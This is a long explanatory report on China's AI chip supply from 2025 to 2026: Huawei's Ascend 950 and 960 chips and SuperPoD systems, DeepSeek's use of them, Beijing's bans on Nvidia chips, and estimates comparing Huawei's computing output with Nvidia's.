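Later events make "turning point" look premature for large models. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing six people, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. The Wall Street Journal later reported that DeepSeek had first tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers and found the results inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*. In 2026 DeepSeek planned to install 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, but these were for inference, TechNode (2026) reported.

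### Alibaba and Baidu's own chips

Companies that did not want to buy from a competitor could design their own chips. On 11 September 2025 (Sophia, 2025, *Alibaba, Baidu begin using their own chips for training AI models*), Liu reported that Alibaba and Baidu had started training models on chips they had designed themselves. Four people with direct knowledge told her that these chips were partly replacing Nvidia's, and she saw the move as a sign that Chinese AI was separating from Western chip suppliers, according to The Information.

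Alibaba had used its own chips for smaller models since early 2025, and Baidu was experimenting with its Kunlun P800 to train new versions of its Ernie model, according to Reuters' *Alibaba Baidu begin using own chips to train AI models*. Both still used Nvidia for their most advanced work. Three employees who had used Alibaba's chip told The Information that it could compete with the H20. The H20 is a modest standard, since the US had allowed it into China because it was weak. Alibaba's employees are also not neutral judges of their company's chip.

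When Liu reported in June that Alibaba had not ordered many Huawei chips, Alibaba had already been training models on its own chips for months. Its reluctance to buy Ascend therefore did not always reflect a preference for Nvidia. Huawei's sales alone also understate how far China has replaced American chips, and Huawei has to compete with some of the customers it most wants to win.

### From advice to a ban on use

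During 2025, the Chinese government moved from advising these companies on chip purchases to imposing bans. A company can ignore advice at some political risk. A purchasing ban stops new orders but lets the company keep using chips it already owns, while a ban on use rules out even those chips in the data centers it covers.

The 2024 guidance was advisory. But in August 2025, weeks after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, Liu reported in The Information that China's internet regulator had "ordered" ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others to suspend their purchases of Nvidia chips. Three people briefed on the matter said the regulator had cited data security.

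In Reuters' milder account, officials had summoned companies including Tencent and ByteDance to explain their H20 purchases but had not ordered them to stop, according to a September report in The Express Tribune. Olcott and Wu also wrote that Beijing had demanded justifications for H20 orders. Both versions may describe the same meetings, because a company that has to justify each purchase to its regulator may well interpret that as an order to stop.

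Nvidia did not expect to sell many more H20 chips. In an exclusive listed on her author page at The Information, Liu reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to halt production after the Chinese directive. The halt shows that Nvidia took the warnings seriously, but it would have made sense whether or not they were formal orders.

A clearer purchasing ban came in September, when the internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), which relayed a Financial Times report. The Financial Times at first described a ban on "all" Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word "all". Several companies had indicated they would order tens of thousands of the 6000D, although Reuters described demand as tepid. Around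 the same time, Tencent said it had "fully adapted" its AI infrastructure to domestic hardware, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025), though this did not necessarily mean it had bought many Chinese chips.

In November, new guidance from Beijing required data centers with any state funding to use only domestic chips, and those less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips they had already installed, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis.

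Later that month Liu reported that Chinese regulators had blocked ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centers. The article, *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*, came out on 26 November 2025, the same day as Investing.com's summary, *China reportedly bans ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centers* (2025). Two ByteDance employees described the ban. Three people with direct knowledge of the company's purchases said that it had bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, according to The Information. ByteDance had stockpiled the chips because it feared that Washington would cut off supply.

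Liu wrote that ByteDance was "sitting on chips it can't use." This applies to chips it was saving for new data centers, because the reported ban did not cover existing ones. According to Reuters' *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips The Information reports*, ByteDance did not immediately comment. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the ban, saying only that the regulatory landscape kept it from offering a competitive data center chip in China.

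If the two employees were right, the ban removed one of the reasons for waiting that Liu had reported in June, because a stock of Nvidia chips no longer helped a company expand. By April 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed bulk orders for Huawei's next chip, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026), which relayed another of Liu's reports.

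## New Ascend chips, DeepSeek and the gap with Nvidia, 2026

### One chip in two versions

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip in the spring of 2026. Huawei had announced the chip in September 2025, when it published its long-term chip plans for the first time. It promised the 950 series for 2026, the 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028, each with twice the computing power of the one before. Liu's author page at The Information includes coverage of those plans.

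Huawei has since moved part of that schedule forward. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, David Wang, said the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is now due three quarters early, as Peddie (2026) pointed out in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

PR stands for prefill and recommendation, and DT for decode and training. In prefill, the first stage of inference, the chip reads the user's whole prompt. It can work on all the words at once and use each of the model's numbers many times after fetching it from memory, so its speed depends mostly on how fast it does arithmetic. In decode, the second stage, the chip writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has to fetch the model's numbers again for every token, so the main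 limit is usually memory speed. Training needs both fast arithmetic and fast memory.

The two versions of the 950 have the same processor dies but different memory, probably because HBM was scarce. At the start of 2026 CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, made too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips, but plenty of LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used memory similar to LPDDR in the 950PR and saved its HBM for the 950DT, which was due in the fourth quarter. Shan and Patel (2026), however, ran speed tests on a 950PR and list its memory as HBM in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. Either way, the 950PR's memory has half the bandwidth of the older 910C's.

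### Linking thousands of chips

Huawei's newer systems join far more chips than its CloudMatrix 384, which fills 16 racks. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the fourth quarter of 2026, joins up to 8,192 chips, and the Atlas 960 SuperPoD would raise that to 15,488 a year later.

On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion operations a second and an Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion. Huawei therefore needs 486 chips to match the arithmetic speed of the 72 in one Nvidia rack. A full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have about 17 times the rack's speed, but with 114 times as many chips.

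The chips must also exchange data quickly. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. CloudMatrix 384 can do this too, but at less than half the speed per chip. Huawei can't build such a network for 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in levels: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD. Neighboring chips have fast direct links, but data traveling between distant pods shares connections that may be congested. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes a second per chip, which Epoch AI takes to mean 1 terabyte in each direction. A chip can put data into the network at that rate, but the data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

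Software can reduce the problem by keeping most of the traffic local. Many current models also suit this design because they are made up of "experts," smaller networks, only a few of which process each token. Huawei can spread the experts across many chips, so each chip has less to store and calculate. The chips then exchange many small messages, which depend less on the bandwidth of each link.

The extra hardware adds to power use, which was already high in CloudMatrix 384. A larger network needs more switches and optical modules, which also take up space and fail more often. Huawei plans to cut the power its connections use with a new optical design for the 960, which will not be ready until 2027, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

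Wang said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, but he did not say how large the systems were. Huawei also has not published measurements of how fast data moves across a full SuperPoD.

### Why the large buyers came back

In March 2026 two people told Reuters that tests of the 950PR had gone well and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it (*Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders*, 2026). Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of the chips that year at around 50,000 yuan ($6,900) each. A version with faster HBM, presumably the 950DT, would cost about 70,000 yuan. Liu reported bulk orders a week later, in April.

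The sources said the chip had only slightly more raw computing power than the 910C. Customers were happier with its response speed and its compatibility with CUDA. Earlier Ascend chips applied each instruction to a whole block of numbers, and programmers had to arrange their data to fit. Nvidia programmers instead write instructions for a single thread, and the hardware runs many threads at once. The 950 supports both methods, so developers can move CUDA code to it with less rewriting.

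The new chip also supports the compact FP8 number format, which the 910C lacked. That deals with one of the complaints from 2025 and eases the one about software. Developers still found CANN well behind CUDA in the spring of 2026, though, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. It is unclear whether the 950 runs cooler than the 910C. A better chip also doesn't reduce the risk of US penalties or customers' reluctance to depend on a competitor.

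Customers also had fewer alternatives. Sales of Nvidia's H200 stalled because Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told companies to limit Nvidia chips to their operations abroad. Nvidia's data center revenue was $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, and H200 shipments under the US licenses brought in less than 1 percent of that, according to Huxiu.

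By August Huawei had sold out of the 910C in China, Amanda Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*. In October Eric Xu, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Ascend production fell far short of domestic demand and urged suppliers to produce more. He also said that, by Huawei's own data, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, but he gave no figures.

Prices rose as a result. The 950PR cost more than 80,000 yuan by October, and Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Buyers who had turned down the 910C a year earlier were now paying more than Huawei's original price for its successor.

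Many Chinese companies had rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centers to train their models, but in November the US tightened its rules on this remote use. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 but was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and rentals to Chinese suppliers, according to sources cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance were also moving part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers.

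Huawei won't get all of that money. Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from its own T-Head unit, ByteDance on chips it designs itself, and Tencent may turn to Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. The same sources said that Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new US rule "sets everyone back in China."

### What DeepSeek does with Huawei's chips

DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia chips and used the 950PR for inference. In June 2026 a team from Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen used Huawei chips for part of the training process. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that the team had completed "post-training" of V4-Pro, DeepSeek's largest model, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The Shenzhen government announced the result. DeepSeek was not one of the named partners.

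Training from scratch, or pre-training, starts with random numbers and adjusts them using an enormous amount of text. Post-training starts with a model that can already write and trains it to follow instructions and safety rules. The Shenzhen team updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's numbers, so the 910C can do the calculations needed to train a model of that size. But pre-training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, and the project did not test Ascend at that scale.

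Remarks that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made to investors leaked online in July. He said that China lagged the United States in computing resources rather than talent and that Chinese chips had a historic opportunity to replace foreign ones, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026). According to the headline, he predicted that Huawei could make Nvidia unnecessary within a year. He also said DeepSeek had enough computing power only for models with around 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. V4-Pro is far larger, so he may have meant only the parameters a model uses for each token. DeepSeek suspended a funding round after the remarks spread, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*.

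Two articles in The Information that autumn described closer cooperation, but neither can be credited to Liu because no byline is visible. In September, *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cited two people who said Liang had told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority and had to work. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. Liang was raising money, so he had reason to sound confident about his chip supply.

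In October The Information reported, again citing two people, that DeepSeek was helping to shape future Ascend chips and that its role went beyond the usual conversations between a chipmaker and a customer. DeepSeek may have done something similar for Nvidia. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said that Jensen Huang once visited DeepSeek to ask its engineers for advice and that they suggested changes to Nvidia's chip design, according to *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

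On 30 September DeepSeek publicly released versions of several of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. One of them, TileLang, lets a developer write a kernel in a Python-like language and compile it for either Nvidia or Huawei chips. On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend, along with speed figures from two hours of normal service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, and that the model typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds and then wrote about 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the prompt text, which made the quick start much easier.

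Those figures came from 950DT machines, according to Phoenix, so by 1 December Huawei had delivered at least some chips of the version meant for training. If Liang meant those chips, the first ones arrived on time. If he meant the 960DT, those chips are not due until 2027. Either way, DeepSeek has only shown the 950DT running a finished model.

TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's November report that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend. After the failed attempt with R2 in 2025, a completed V5 would be much better evidence of the chips' ability to train such models than another plan.

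### How the chips compare

The table gives peak speeds in teraflops, or trillions of operations a second. FP4 numbers use half as many bits as FP8 numbers, so they are faster to process but less precise. The Ascend figures come from Epoch AI, and most of the Nvidia figures come from the company's own specifications.

| Chip | FP8 speed (teraflops) | FP4 speed (teraflops) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
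|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | No FP4 hardware | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | No FP4 hardware | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | No FP4 hardware | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | About 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

One cannot check the common claim that the 950PR is 2.87 times as powerful as the H20 without knowing which variant and number format it refers to. By the table's figures, the 950PR is about 3.4 times as fast in FP8. Comparing its FP4 speed with the H20's FP8 speed gives a ratio of 6.8, but this is misleading because the formats differ. A ratio of 2.87 would fit a 950PR that reached about 850 teraflops in FP8. Such a chip may exist, since Shan and Patel found that Huawei sells many variants of the 950 with different numbers of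 working cores.

The claim also leaves out memory bandwidth, which is 2.5 times as high on the H20 as on the 950PR. If a chip must read 80 gigabytes of a model's weights to write each token, the H20 needs at least 20 milliseconds per token and the 950PR at least 50. The 950PR can therefore read a long prompt faster than the H20 but still write the answer more slowly. The 950DT matches the H20's memory bandwidth and is faster at arithmetic, but Huawei can make far fewer of them.

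Number formats also explain how the 950PR can be only slightly faster than the 910C. Epoch AI puts the 910C at about 780 teraflops using 16-bit numbers and the 950 at 1,000 using 8-bit numbers, so part of the improvement comes from less precise arithmetic.

### How much computing power Huawei can supply

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026: 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. DeepSeek's planned data center in Inner Mongolia would use 160,000 of the 950DTs, or half.

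Epoch AI compares companies by converting their chips into H100 equivalents, based on arithmetic speed. The 950 counts as about half an H100. Huawei's output comes to the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6 percent.

The memory supply is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT gives Huawei three-quarters of its HBM and that Huawei uses up a stockpile of foreign HBM from 2024. It estimates smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, a method it calls highly speculative. But even if Huawei made twice as many 950DTs, its output would rise only to about 4.5 percent of Nvidia's.

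These figures are also for theoretical output, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real disadvantage is larger because its software makes less use of the hardware. The 4 percent figure compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales, so it is consistent with Xu's claim that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China.

The shortage of HBM is severe. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's executives also blame a shortage of advanced factories. Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, said that China cannot make enough advanced chips for both phones and AI, according to Huxiu. Both shortages could limit Huawei at once, because a 950DT needs processor dies as well as HBM.

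Huawei argues that the gap is narrowing anyway. Guo Ping, who chairs its supervisory board, told new employees that the company was "closing the gap by innovating chip architectures." Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, agrees that the "effective gap" is shrinking, and credits better packaging, larger systems and software designed together with the hardware.

The evidence for progress in software is fairly good. Shan and Patel, who examined DeepSeek's new tools and tested the chip, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA. The two assessments may apply to different users, since a company with DeepSeek's engineers can get good results from software that a smaller company could not get to work.

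The gap between individual chips is growing. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 in FP4, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027 as newer chips arrive. The Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, should be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits to fit more into the same area. Huawei says its first phone chip to use the method, in 2026, has 54 percent more transistors per square millimeter and uses 41 percent less power. Stacking is harder with AI chips because they are larger and much hotter, and a defect in either layer can ruin both. Huawei doesn't plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected to ship stacked chips made on a more advanced process.
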